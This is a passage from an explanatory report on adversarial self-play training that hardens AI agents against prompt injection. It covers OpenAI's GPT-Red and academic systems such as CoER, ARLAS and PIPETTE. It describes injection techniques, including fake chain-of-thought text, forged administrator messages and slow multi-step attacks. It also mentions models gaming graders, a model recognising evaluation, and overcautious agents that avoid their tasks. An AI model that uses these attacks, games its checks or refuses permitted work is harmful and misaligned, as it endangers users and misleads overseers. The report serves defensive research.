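GPT-Red now drafts its attack, using a terminal where it can write files and run programs, and a tool that puts a draft in the chosen place, runs the defender and returns the result. The result can include the defender's whole run and the verdicts of judging models. It often also includes log-likelihoods, which measure the probability the defender assigned to each piece of text. An attacker can use these to tell a draft that nearly worked from one that was hopeless, which a pass or fail alone would not show. GPT-Red can run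 only a limited number of tests, but few real adversaries would get such detailed feedback.

GPT-Red uses the terminal to test attacks in bulk. In one run that Wallace and colleagues published, the defender had to classify messages by the first European car brand they contained. GPT-Red wrote a short program that tried five versions of an attack five times each. Four versions fooled the defender every time, and the other fooled it once. GPT-Red submitted one of the four.

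Wallace and colleagues tested whether rehearsal helps by giving the tool to a model that had not been trained as an attacker. For the same number of queries to the defender, refining one attack step by step broke more tasks than making independent attempts, and the difference grew with the number of queries.

After GPT-Red submits its attack, the training program discards the practice runs and checks that the attack is legitimate. The checks, some of them ordinary programs and others language models, can reject an attack for reasons such as being too long or not matching the format the tool would have produced. A rejected attack earns nothing. If the attack passes, the program inserts it and the defender resumes its task from that point. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task. Reinforcement learning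 then updates both models.

These checks do not stop the attacker from exploiting the scoring. In one case, the defender's rules banned certain symbols, and an attacking model asked for a reply in Chinese. The automatic grader counted that reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such edge cases as common tricks. A defender that trains on them may learn more about the grader's quirks than about real adversaries.

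### Why GPT-Red faces many defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often fell into mode collapse, settling on a narrow class of attacks, because one recipe that beat that defender earned the full reward. Wallace and colleagues added defenders with different strengths so that a single recipe would not work against all of them. The attacker then had to probe each defender for its particular weakness.

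To test whether the attacker adapted to its opponent, the researchers trained an attacker against nine defenders that were not learning. They then replayed the attacks it had found against each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always work on the new targets, which suggests that the attacker had been adapting. This is a reason for an army to train against several different staff agents even if it plans to use only one.

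Self-play can also cycle, with the attacker switching between strategies without getting better overall. Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate rise and dip as the defender learned to resist one approach and the attacker moved on to another. They tested for forgetting by matching saved versions of the attacker with earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers were nearly always better against every version, so the attacker was building up skills rather than cycling. An attacker trained against a fixed defender was good at beating that defender but worse against others, and more prone to mode collapse.

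Wallace and colleagues also compared defenders trained against a trained attacker with defenders trained against an untrained one, both with and without the rehearsal tool. Those that faced the trained attacker became the most robust, and did so fastest. This is good evidence for self-play, but the comparison used a smaller GPT-5 model and measured only direct injections. It does not show how much self-play adds for a full-sized agent reading documents written by strangers.

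For the full run, Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained it against defenders that included OpenAI's most robust earlier models. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, which made it the largest safety training run anyone had documented. Few armed forces could afford to repeat that for their own staff agent, so it would be easier for them to buy a model that has already had the training.

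### How strong the attacker became

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on a copy of a public contest in which people had written indirect injections against AI agents. The scenarios and goals differed from those in its training, and the target was GPT-5.1. They report in the blog post announcing GPT-Red that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers.

Some of that lead comes from testing draft attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, which was not trained as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test drafts first. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss, and a contest with scenarios fixed in advance gives people little chance to try them.

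In a second test, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. The attacker could choose which scenario to try next and apply what it learned in one to another. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easier scenarios but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-Red on a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs had supplied the machine, and an AI agent set prices, ordered stock and talked to customers over Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It had to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, get the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It did all three on the real machine, using a message with forged details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator.

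The vending machine attack shows that an attack rehearsed on a simulation can work on the real system, even when the attacker does not know exactly how that system is built. A single case is not enough to estimate a success rate. An enemy that obtained a copy of a staff agent, or built a close imitation, could rehearse in the same way and send nothing suspicious until the attack was ready.

An early version of GPT-Red also discovered what Wallace and colleagues call the "fake chain-of-thought" attack. Current models write out private reasoning before they act. The planted text imitates this reasoning, and the defender treats it as its own earlier reasoning and acts on the conclusion. Attacks of this kind emerged only later in training, after simple attempts to override the model's instructions had appeared early on.

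The vending-machine and fake chain-of-thought attacks both deceive the agent about who wrote something. GPT-Red's training therefore covers one kind of false belief, the kind that makes a stranger's instruction look authoritative. But checking where a text came from would not expose the informant's lie at the river, because the message really came through the intelligence office.

### How GPT-5.6 fares against GPT-Red and against others

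After GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to generate a set of attacks and mixed them with ordinary tasks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, a production model. GPT-Red therefore did not learn from GPT-5.6's responses, as it had from the defenders' responses during self-play.

Earlier models had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's forerunners. The first was GPT-5.2 according to the paper, but GPT-5.3 according to the blog post. GPT-5.1 predates this training in both accounts, so it can serve as the baseline. But GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, so some of its improvement may be unrelated to GPT-Red.

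According to the paper, fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-5.1 but only 4.1% of the time against GPT-5.6. (The blog post rounds these to "upwards of 95%" and below 10%.) GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the GPT-5.6 models, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but its failure rate depends heavily on the attack. The table adds a result from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a later model, which also gives figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

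| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, in the copied contest | Below 4% |
| Stored fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% |
| Attacks and types of task held back from training | 11% to just under 50% |
| People's attacks from the 2025 contest, replayed | 0% |
| Gray Swan's 2026 attacks, up to 15 attempts | 27.0% |

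To test whether the training generalises, Wallace and colleagues sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each type of task, and all the attacks on coding agents. GPT-5.6's success rate as a defender rose above 50% on all the held-back material and reached 89% on some of it. The training did generalise, but the failure rate was still far higher than 0.05%. Part of the difference arises because the test used attacks chosen for their strength, while the lower figures average over all of GPT-Red's attempts. Wallace and colleagues add that grading errors keep any model from a perfect score on some tests.

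The 0% result on human-written attacks is probably the weakest evidence of robustness to other attackers, because those attacks were static and written in 2025 for older models. The test by Gray Swan, an AI security company, used 1,810 attacks from contests it ran in 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 27.0%.

Another experiment in the same system card more closely resembles the situation of a staff agent that gets messages from other agents. OpenAI gave models a browsing task and access to a simulated message board already filled with improper instructions, such as to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so 52% is not an estimate of how often it happens in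 normal use. The result does show that a model can resist nearly all attacks from the attacker it trained against and still follow improper instructions from an unknown source in a setting its training did not prepare it for.

### Whether the training made GPT-5.6 too suspicious

A model could get low scores like these by refusing more often, although rewarding the defender for finishing its task discourages this. Wallace and colleagues write that they tested GPT-5.6 for excessive refusals and that its normal capabilities were unaffected. Neither the paper nor the blog post gives figures for those tests.

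Those figures would matter a good deal to an army. An honest road survey might warn readers to send heavy vehicles by another route because a bridge is weak. The warning is phrased as an instruction, but it also contains important information, which an agent that has learned to disregard instructions in documents should still use. If the agent left the weak bridge out of its summary, a general test for refusals could miss the mistake, because the agent would not have refused anything. To detect such omissions, an evaluator would have to put harmless instructions like this one in honest documents and count how often the agent left out the information in them.

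Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has also had less training on images, on content-policy jailbreaks (attempts to get forbidden help from a model) and on attacks that take several turns of conversation. They plan to expand training in all three areas. Multi-turn attacks matter most for the repeated games in the CSIS proposal, though even a long conversation is much shorter than a campaign.

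### Keeping a strong attacker in-house

OpenAI deliberately built GPT-Red to be good at making agents leak data and run hostile code. To address the risk this creates, Wallace and colleagues keep it separate from the models OpenAI deploys. Customers get models that GPT-Red has helped make more resistant to such attacks, but nobody outside the company has access to GPT-Red itself.

That is a reasonable answer to misuse by customers, but it does less to prevent theft or accidents inside the company, so the attacker's safety also depends on OpenAI's internal security. OpenAI's system card refers to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI ran its training and evaluations. OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation and encrypts the stored versions of its most capable models.

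Secrecy also cannot stop others from finding the same attacks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that another research group discovered the fake chain-of-thought attack at about the same time, and they have published their training method in some detail. A state with enough computing power could build its own version. On balance, this favours building one for defence, because a developer gains little by not looking for weaknesses if adversaries will find them anyway. Keeping GPT-Red secret does, however, prevent outsiders from using it to test other companies' agents.

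The balance is harder to strike for an army. An enemy who stole an attacker trained against the army's own staff agent could use it to exploit that agent's weaknesses during a battle. The army would have to guard the attacker as closely as its war plans, and retrain the staff agent quickly if the attacker leaked.

### Newer models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI continued the GPT-Red approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. On the company's internal test of indirect injections, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%. On direct injections, it resisted 99.99%. On Gray Swan's attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

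Failures therefore became about 18 times rarer on the test built around OpenAI's own attacker, but only about three times rarer on Gray Swan's outside test. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the internal one is an average per query and Gray Swan's allows 15 tries. But if each try had the same independent chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would imply a drop from about 2.1% to 0.6% per attempt, still only a factor of three and a half. The training carries over to other people's attacks, but a developer that tested only against its own attacker would overestimate the gain.

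Later releases may not keep every improvement. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card for OpenAI's more recent GPT-6.2 as reporting "regressions in jailbreak resistance", after which the company adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks differ from injections, but the regressions are a reason to test each new version. The same card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model is more careful in tests than in actual use, its test scores will overstate its robustness.

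Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also had strong results. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on it failed in all 129 browser scenarios. On Gray Swan's general test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic and OpenAI reported results on different sets of Gray Swan's attacks, so these percentages do not show that Claude is safer than GPT-6 Astra.

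Zero failures in the 129 browser scenarios does not rule out failures against real attacks. If the scenarios were a random sample of those attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, because an adversary chooses its attacks to suit the target, so this limit may not hold.

Attack success also depends on the number of attempts and the kind of software the agent is using. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 98% by the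 20th attempt. The lower observed rate suggests that some scenarios were easy to break and others resisted almost every attack. Newer models do much better, but the pattern still matters to an army whose enemy can plant hundreds of documents and needs only one to work. The army could not tell from an average failure rate which of its staff agent's tasks are easy to attack.

Anthropic and Google have both used adversarial training, though neither has described anything on GPT-Red's scale. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of the more common method, in which the developer rewards a model for resisting attacks from human red-teamers, language models not specially trained to attack, or real incidents. Google's researchers published their lessons from defending Gemini the same year. They attacked successive versions of Gemini with methods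 that adapted to its responses, and trained it on injections from an automated attacker. Wallace and colleagues place that work among earlier efforts that either relied on prompted attackers or trained attackers for narrow goals in a few settings. Two of them, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr, also co-wrote the Gemini paper.

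## CoER and its forerunners: training attacker and defender together

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red in-house, so outsiders cannot retrain it without one part to see what that part does. Academic groups have run many such tests on similar systems of their own, some of which came out before GPT-Red. These systems are built from small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and train attacker and defender together, which the researchers call co-evolution.

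### Self-RedTeam: one model on both sides

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in 2025. Self-RedTeam deals with jailbreaks rather than injections, so the attacker is the user and the defender has no tools. One language model plays both roles under different instructions.

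In each round, the attacker receives a seed prompt, either a harmful request or a similar harmless one. In one pair, the harmful request is for a program that deletes government files, and the harmless one is for a program that reads public files. The attacker rewrites a harmful request to disguise its purpose, or a harmless one to look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. The attacker and defender each reason privately before writing.

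A judging model then decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender gains points for a harmless answer and for refusing only when it should, and the attacker gets the opposite score on both. A defender that refused everything would therefore lose points on every harmless prompt. The attacker also loses points if its rewriting turns a harmful request into a harmless one or the reverse, so that training continues to include both kinds.

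Training only one side worked less well than training both. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. On a set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded against the original Qwen2.5-14B model 74.2% of the time. Training the defender on fixed attacks reduced this to 50.5%, and self-play reduced it to 37.2%. In a talk on the project, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) attributed the difference to incentives, since the attacker has to find a new attack once the defender has patched the old one.

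Jaques also reported that harmful outputs fell by up to 95%. Llama 3.1 8B showed a drop of that size on plain requests, from 6.3% to 0.3%. It still failed on 21.4% of disguised requests, down from 67.5%.

### What the equilibrium guarantee assumes

The word "provably" in the talk's title refers to a theorem about the game

$$\min_{A}\,\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim A}\big[\,r(p,\,D(p))\,\big]$$

The attacker's strategy $A$ produces a prompt $p$, the defender's strategy $D$ produces an answer $D(p)$, and $r$ is the judge's score. An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores 0 or more, and a bare refusal scores 0. By the theorem, the defender answers every possible prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium.

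The proof is by contradiction. If some prompt got an unsafe answer at equilibrium, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would score −1, the lowest possible score. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the defender must already be scoring −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything. No player can gain by switching strategies at a Nash equilibrium, so no such prompt can exist.

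Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not promise that training will reach one. The failure rates above show that training had not reached it. "Safe" also means whatever the judge scores as safe, so a kind of harm that the judge overlooks could survive even at equilibrium. The gains did hold up when other judges did the scoring, which is some reassurance. The proof also assumes an attacker that can send any prompt. If a real attacker never finds a prompt that defeats the defender, the defender isn't trained to resist it, and training can settle with the weakness still there.

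Equilibrium play protects a chatbot completely only because the chatbot can always decline to answer, which is assumed to be harmless. That assumption fits a staff agent poorly, because a brigade's reserve has to be somewhere, and an agent that recommends nothing may leave it at the wrong crossing. In the river game with perfect decoys, the brigade lost 0.75 per crossing on average even at equilibrium.

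Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, raise the further objection that the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose the defender answers one prompt well nine times in ten, scoring 0.5, and dangerously the tenth time, scoring −1, for an average of 0.35. If the defender can average no better than 0 on another prompt, the attacker will always send that one, and the defender loses nothing by leaving the flaw in place. Wen and colleagues use a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Then, if every prompt has a safe fallback, every answer the defender might give is safe. They concede that nobody can compute such an equilibrium for a large language model, so their training only approximates it.

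MAGIC also uses separate models for attacker and defender and trains them in turn, because Wen and colleagues think the two roles pull a shared set of parameters in opposite directions. On one set of disguised requests, attacks succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 36.5% of the time before training, 25.5% after Self-RedTeam and 2.3% after MAGIC. Separate models may not be the reason for MAGIC's lower rate, because its attacker also began with worked examples of 20 strategies, and the same judge scored both its training and its tests.

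In the most interesting comparison, the defender trained against a frozen attacker. It then let through 12.7% of attacks on another set of disguised requests, compared with 19.8% for the defender trained against a learning attacker. But it answered only 81.2% of harmless questions in a separate test, while the other defender answered 94.5%. Training against a learning attacker seems to have taught the defender more about when not to refuse than about how to resist.

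### ARLAS and DMAST: from chatbots to web agents

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues at Google, 2025) applies the attacker-defender game to agents that browse the web. In its system, ARLAS, the attacker adds text to a web page before each of the agent's steps. The attacker wins if the agent reveals any of the user's private information, and the agent wins if it finishes the task without doing so.

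Wang and colleagues train their agent against attackers drawn at random from all earlier versions to keep self-play from cycling. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, so that it looks for new weaknesses instead of repeating tricks that fool outdated agents.

On unseen tasks of the kind used in training, the ARLAS agent leaked less than the agents it was compared with, against every attacker it faced. The gains were much smaller on AgentDojo, a separate set of tasks and attacks. With Gemma 3 12B as the starting model, attack success fell from 6.3% to 5.4% and task success rose from 24.4% to 25.8%. With Qwen3 14B, attack success fell from 1.6% to 1.4%. When the Gemma agent was trained without past attackers, attack success against it was 6.6%, no better than before training, and Wang and colleagues conclude that past attackers are critical. However, they also tested SPAG, an older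 self-play method that doesn't use past attackers, and its attack success was 5.4%, the same as with ARLAS.

In *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training* (DMAST), Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read a web page as both a screenshot and a text outline. The attacker edits the page's underlying code, which changes both consistently. A staff agent faces a similar problem when a decoy in a photograph matches an informant's false report. Before any training, attacks that changed only the text obtained private data 24.1% of the time. Changing only the screenshot worked 34.4% of the time, and changing the text to match raised that only to 35.7%.

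DMAST trains an agent in three stages. The agent first imitates a stronger model. It is then trained on attacked pages paired with reasoning that sticks to the task and never mentions the attack. A helper model that is given both the clean and the attacked page writes this reasoning. In the last stage, the agent plays against an attacker that shares its parameters.

| Stage of DMAST training | Attack success | Task success |
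|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Imitation | 36.4% | 5.1% |
| Attacked pages with task-focused reasoning | 36.7% | 8.2% |
| Self-play | 21.4% | 10.2% |

These results come from about 100 tasks on realistic websites not used in training. Most of the safety gain came from self-play. The rise in task success was about four tasks, which is within the margin of error, but a larger test on simpler pages showed a clear rise from 14.0% to 25.7%. Instructing the untrained agent to be careful cut attack success on the realistic sites to 8.2%, but the agent then completed only 3.1% of its tasks, mostly because it avoided acting. With the same instructions, the trained agent had an attack success rate of 7.2% and completed 8.2% of its tasks.

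ARLAS and DMAST share a flaw in their rewards. Both give the agent −1 for leaking data and −1 for failing the task without leaking any. An agent that is going to fail the task therefore gets the same reward whether or not it leaks data, and these agents fail most of the time.

### CoER's game and its rewards

CoER (co-evolution and refinement) is the most complete of these systems. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built it at South China University of Technology from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that serves as both attacker and defender. The defender carries out tasks in seven areas, including banking, travel, shopping and office work, while the attacker plants instructions in what the defender's tools return.

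Zhang and colleagues describe this as a partially observable, general-sum Markov game, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the current action. The state includes the contents of the accounts and files, what each player has done, where the attacker has already written, and the number of steps left. The game is partially observable because neither player sees the whole state. The defender sees its task and what the tools return, but the attacker's text is not marked. The attacker sees its own goal, the defender's public actions, the text around its injection and its earlier attempts, but not the defender's private reasoning. "General-sum" means that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. For example, when an attack fails, whether the task gets done matters to the defender but not to the attacker.

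The attacker can write once at each of several points in a task, so it can respond to what the defender does. In one shopping task, the defender ignored the first injection and decided to search more widely. In the next injection, the attacker claimed that the search results were incomplete and that seeing the full catalogue required a verification step. With up to three injections per task, a trained attacker beat the original model 38.8% of the time when it could see the defender's responses and its own earlier attempts, and 29.6% when it could not. Neither player remembers earlier tasks, so the attacker cannot use them to build trust before attacking.

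The defender's reward depends on how the whole task ends:

$$R_D=\begin{cases}\;\;\,1 & \text{the task is done and the attack failed}\\ -0.2 & \text{the task is not done and the attack failed}\\ -1 & \text{the attack succeeded}\end{cases}$$

The attacker earns a reward of 1 if the attack succeeds, or 0.05 if it fails but every injection followed the required format. Programs determine the outcome by checking the agent's actions and the resulting state. This avoids the fallible judge used in Self-RedTeam, but it works only for goals that a program can check, such as a payment or a leaked phone number. It would be harder to score whether an attacker had given the agent a false belief, such as where the enemy will cross.

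One of the published cases shows how the rewards work. The user asks the agent to deal with an urgent email and buy some light bulbs, and a fake system notice contains an instruction to send out a phone number. The original model buys the bulbs and then sends the number. Because the attack succeeded, the outcome is worth −1. After joint training, the agent buys the bulbs, identifies the notice as phishing and refuses to send the number. After CoER's final stage, it buys the bulbs and ignores the notice. Both of these outcomes are worth 1. In a separate case, the finished agent avoided a malicious change to a code repository but then wrote an incomplete command and never finished the user's task, an outcome worth −0.2.

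If *s* is the share of tasks the defender completes safely and *a* is the attack success rate, the remaining share, 1 − *s* − *a*, consists of safe failures. The average reward is then

$$s-a-0.2\,(1-s-a)\;=\;1.2\,s-0.8\,a-0.2$$

An agent that never does anything scores −0.2. The original model, with 39.6% safe completions and 41.3% attack success, would average about −0.06, which is barely better. The finished CoER agent would average about 0.71.

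These numbers also determine how much risk the agent should accept. Suppose it can stop now for a reward of −0.2, or continue with a probability *q* of being compromised and otherwise finish the task. Continuing is worth (1 − *q*) − *q*, or 1 − 2*q*, which is better than stopping whenever *q* is below 60%. This strongly discourages the agent from stopping too early, which may suit a shopping assistant. An army would probably want an agent that holds its war plans to stop at a much lower risk. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require setting the penalty for compromise at −11.

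The light-bulb case also illustrates that neither system rewards the agent for reporting an attack. The agent gets the same reward for silently ignoring an attack as for identifying it, and DMAST deliberately trains its agent to stay silent. A commander would want to know that someone had planted a notice in the brigade's files, since it may reveal what the enemy wants.

### Past opponents and verified demonstrations

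CoER's attacker starts by imitating 3,995 successful attacks by two stronger models, because an attacker that never succeeds has little to learn from. The attacker and defender then train together. A quarter of all training tasks contain no attack. In 40% of the rest, the newest attacker faces the newest defender. In 25%, a saved earlier attacker faces the newest defender, and in another 25%, the newest attacker faces a saved earlier defender. In the remaining 10%, the defender faces fixed attacks.

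Past attackers give the defender practice against old tricks, as in ARLAS. CoER adds past defenders, which make the attacker cope with different ways of behaving, much as GPT-Red's varied defenders do. CoER keeps at most four past versions of each role in use and favours those that have scored well.

In the final stage, saved attackers target two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as they carry out training tasks. Zhang and colleagues keep only the runs in which the stronger model finished the task and resisted the attack. They add some successful runs in which no attack was triggered, then fine-tune the defender to imitate all 5,760 runs. A demonstration shows the agent a good move at every step, unlike a single reward at the end of a long task.

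Zhang and colleagues tested each version three times on 1,187 attacked tasks. The attacker came from the joint training and no longer learned between tasks, but still adapted within each one.

| Training of the defender | Attack success | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Alone, against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| With a learning attacker, no past opponents | 28.1% | 52.9% |
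| With a learning attacker and past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then fine-tuning on demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Training against past opponents lowered attack success by only 2.4 points. Each result comes from a single training run, and the three repetitions varied only the test, so luck in training could explain some of that difference. The effect on the attacker was larger. In a separate comparison, the attacker beat the original model 57.4% of the time when it trained without past opponents, and 65.7% when both sides trained with them. Most of that improvement came from training the attacker against past defenders, which ARLAS did not do.

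### How much credit co-evolution deserves

Joint training produced both the model that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned and the attackers that tested the teachers, so it may account for some of the improvement that, on a quick reading of the table, seems to come almost entirely from imitating better models. To separate these contributions, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two starting models, the original and the jointly trained one, on two sets of demonstrations. In one set the teachers faced fixed attacks, and in the other they faced the saved attackers. The teachers, the number of demonstrations and the amount of training were the same throughout.

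| Starting model | Attacks the teachers faced | Attack success | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fixed | 15.0% | 59.0% |
| Original | Saved attackers | 6.0% | 67.0% |
| Jointly trained | Fixed | 9.0% | 65.0% |
| Jointly trained | Saved attackers | 0.3% | 75.4% |

Copying good teachers, without any co-evolution (the first row), cuts attack success from about 41% to 15% and raises safe completion from about 40% to 59%. Co-evolution then cuts the number of successful attacks from 178 to 3 and raises safe completion to 75%. On these figures, copying accounts for a little over half of the total gain in safe completion, and co-evolution for the rest. Co-evolution also accounts for almost all of the progress against the attacks that were hardest to stop.

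Even this may overstate the benefit of co-evolution. The attacker in the test came from the same joint training as the attackers behind the better demonstrations, so the defender had, in effect, already learned from similar attackers.

Running a larger model without this training is a cheaper alternative for anyone who can afford it. GLM-5.2, the main teacher, had an attack success rate of 0.4% in the same test without the training, and completed 81.5% of all tasks safely. The attacker had been trained against Qwen3.5-9B, so it would probably have done better against GLM-5.2 if it had also trained against that model. Still, an army choosing a staff agent should compare the cost of training a small model with that of running a stronger one.

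### Tests with other attackers

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to break the finished agent. When four saved attackers had two attempts each at every task, the share of tasks in which at least one attack succeeded rose from 0.3% to 5.0%, or from 3 tasks to 59. Lifting the limit on injections within a task made almost no difference. They also froze the defender and let an attacker continue training against it, but the attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.6%. This is encouraging, but an attacker that almost always fails has very little to learn from, so a longer search or a different starting point might have found more successful attacks.

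All of these attackers come from the same small model as the defender, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of attacker could expose weaknesses theirs missed. Their test on AgentLAB, an outside benchmark, suggests they are right. The attacker there was GPT-5.4, which could rewrite a failed attack once. It succeeded 37.4% of the time against the original model, 15.8% against the jointly trained model and 14.1% against the fine-tuned model.

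The fine-tuning that nearly eliminated attacks from familiar opponents barely helped against this one, and joint training provided most of the protection. Safe completion followed the same pattern, rising from 37.8% to 70.4% and then to 77.1%. Co-evolution therefore contributed more here than in Zhang and colleagues' own test, although the final result was much worse. For an army whose enemy will build its own attacker, 14% is a better guide than 0.2%. GPT-5.6 likewise did far better against OpenAI's own attacker than against Gray Swan's attacks.

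Against fixed attacks, however, fine-tuning worked better than joint training. On InjecAgent, another outside benchmark, the more forceful set of injections succeeded 22.7% of the time against the original model, 17.4% after joint training and 2.0% after fine-tuning. The demonstrations seem to have taught the agent to ignore most recognisable injections, but this did not carry over well to an unfamiliar attacker that could revise its attacks.

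Fine-tuning also had drawbacks that don't show up in the averages. On a broader test with a standard injection, safe completion of travel tasks fell from 82.1% after joint training to 67.1% after fine-tuning, although attacks succeeded equally often. With no attack, the finished agent completed 11 of 16 banking tasks, while the original model had completed 15. Long tasks, which would include much staff work, also remained difficult. In the main test, CoER safely completed 84.5% of tasks that normally need three or fewer tool calls, but only 54.3% of those that need eight or more. Attacks explain hardly any of that gap, since they succeeded in only 2 of the 385 long tasks.

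The attacker does not have to be trained for the role. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose model to propose injections and a search program to decide which to develop. The search favours attacks that succeed and take a long time to become apparent. The defender then trains on the attacks that succeeded, and the search starts again from there.

Yang and colleagues chose slow attacks because existing defences handle them badly. They rewrote 48 standard injections by hand so that each one looked like part of a sensible workflow and took effect only after several legitimate steps. The attacker's goals stayed the same, but the success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 6.2% to 20.8%. CoDeL's training cut attack success from 36.4% to 4.2% across three benchmarks, while the agent still completed 83.1% of its tasks under attack.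 Its rewards are also more cautious than CoER's. A step that carries out the attack scores −8, while one that refuses it scores 2 and one that advances the task scores 1.2.

Nobody has yet compared CoDeL directly with CoER. Slow attacks are a particular danger in a headquarters because an officer who checked the staff agent's first few steps after it read a doctored file would find nothing wrong.

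## PIPETTE: when more attacks make a weaker defence

CoER and GPT-Red both rely on the assumption that a more successful attacker gives the defender better practice. He and colleagues tested this by training the same model in the same way on attacks from two sources.

PIPETTE ran two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 560 practice tasks. Each generator is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write injections. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

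He and colleagues then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the formatting used to mark who is speaking in a conversation. TAP and a genetic search are adaptive attacks, in which another language model rewrites the injection up to about 250 times per task, based on how well earlier versions worked. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller one.

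### What 40 tasks can show

Those percentages represent 19 and 11 tasks out of 40. If the samples were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 41 percentage points, which just includes zero. Both copies faced the same 40 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might be more precise, but it would not remove the element of chance in a single training run. He and colleagues also chose tasks on which static attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model, so the results are a stress test of known weak spots and do not estimate how often the agent would fail in general.

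The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and a second training method, imitation. In imitation, the agent learns to act on attacked material as the original model acted on clean material. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
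| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups, but in two of those the margin was only one or two tasks. If each setup were a coin toss, at least three would go that way 31% of the time. The Llama-8B results are also weak evidence about the effect of collection size, because the two generators found almost the same number of attacks on that model (1,783 and 1,671). The main evidence that more attacks made the defence worse is therefore the first row. Even there, the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks finished only 53 of 97 clean tasks, compared with 59 for the other copy, so it may have resisted more attacks partly because it did less.

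The experiment better supports the weaker claim that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to how strong a defence they will produce. This matters to anyone buying an agent, and Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests asking the vendor how many distinct techniques the testing covered, how the agent fared against an attacker allowed hundreds of attempts, and how often the hardened agent still did its job.

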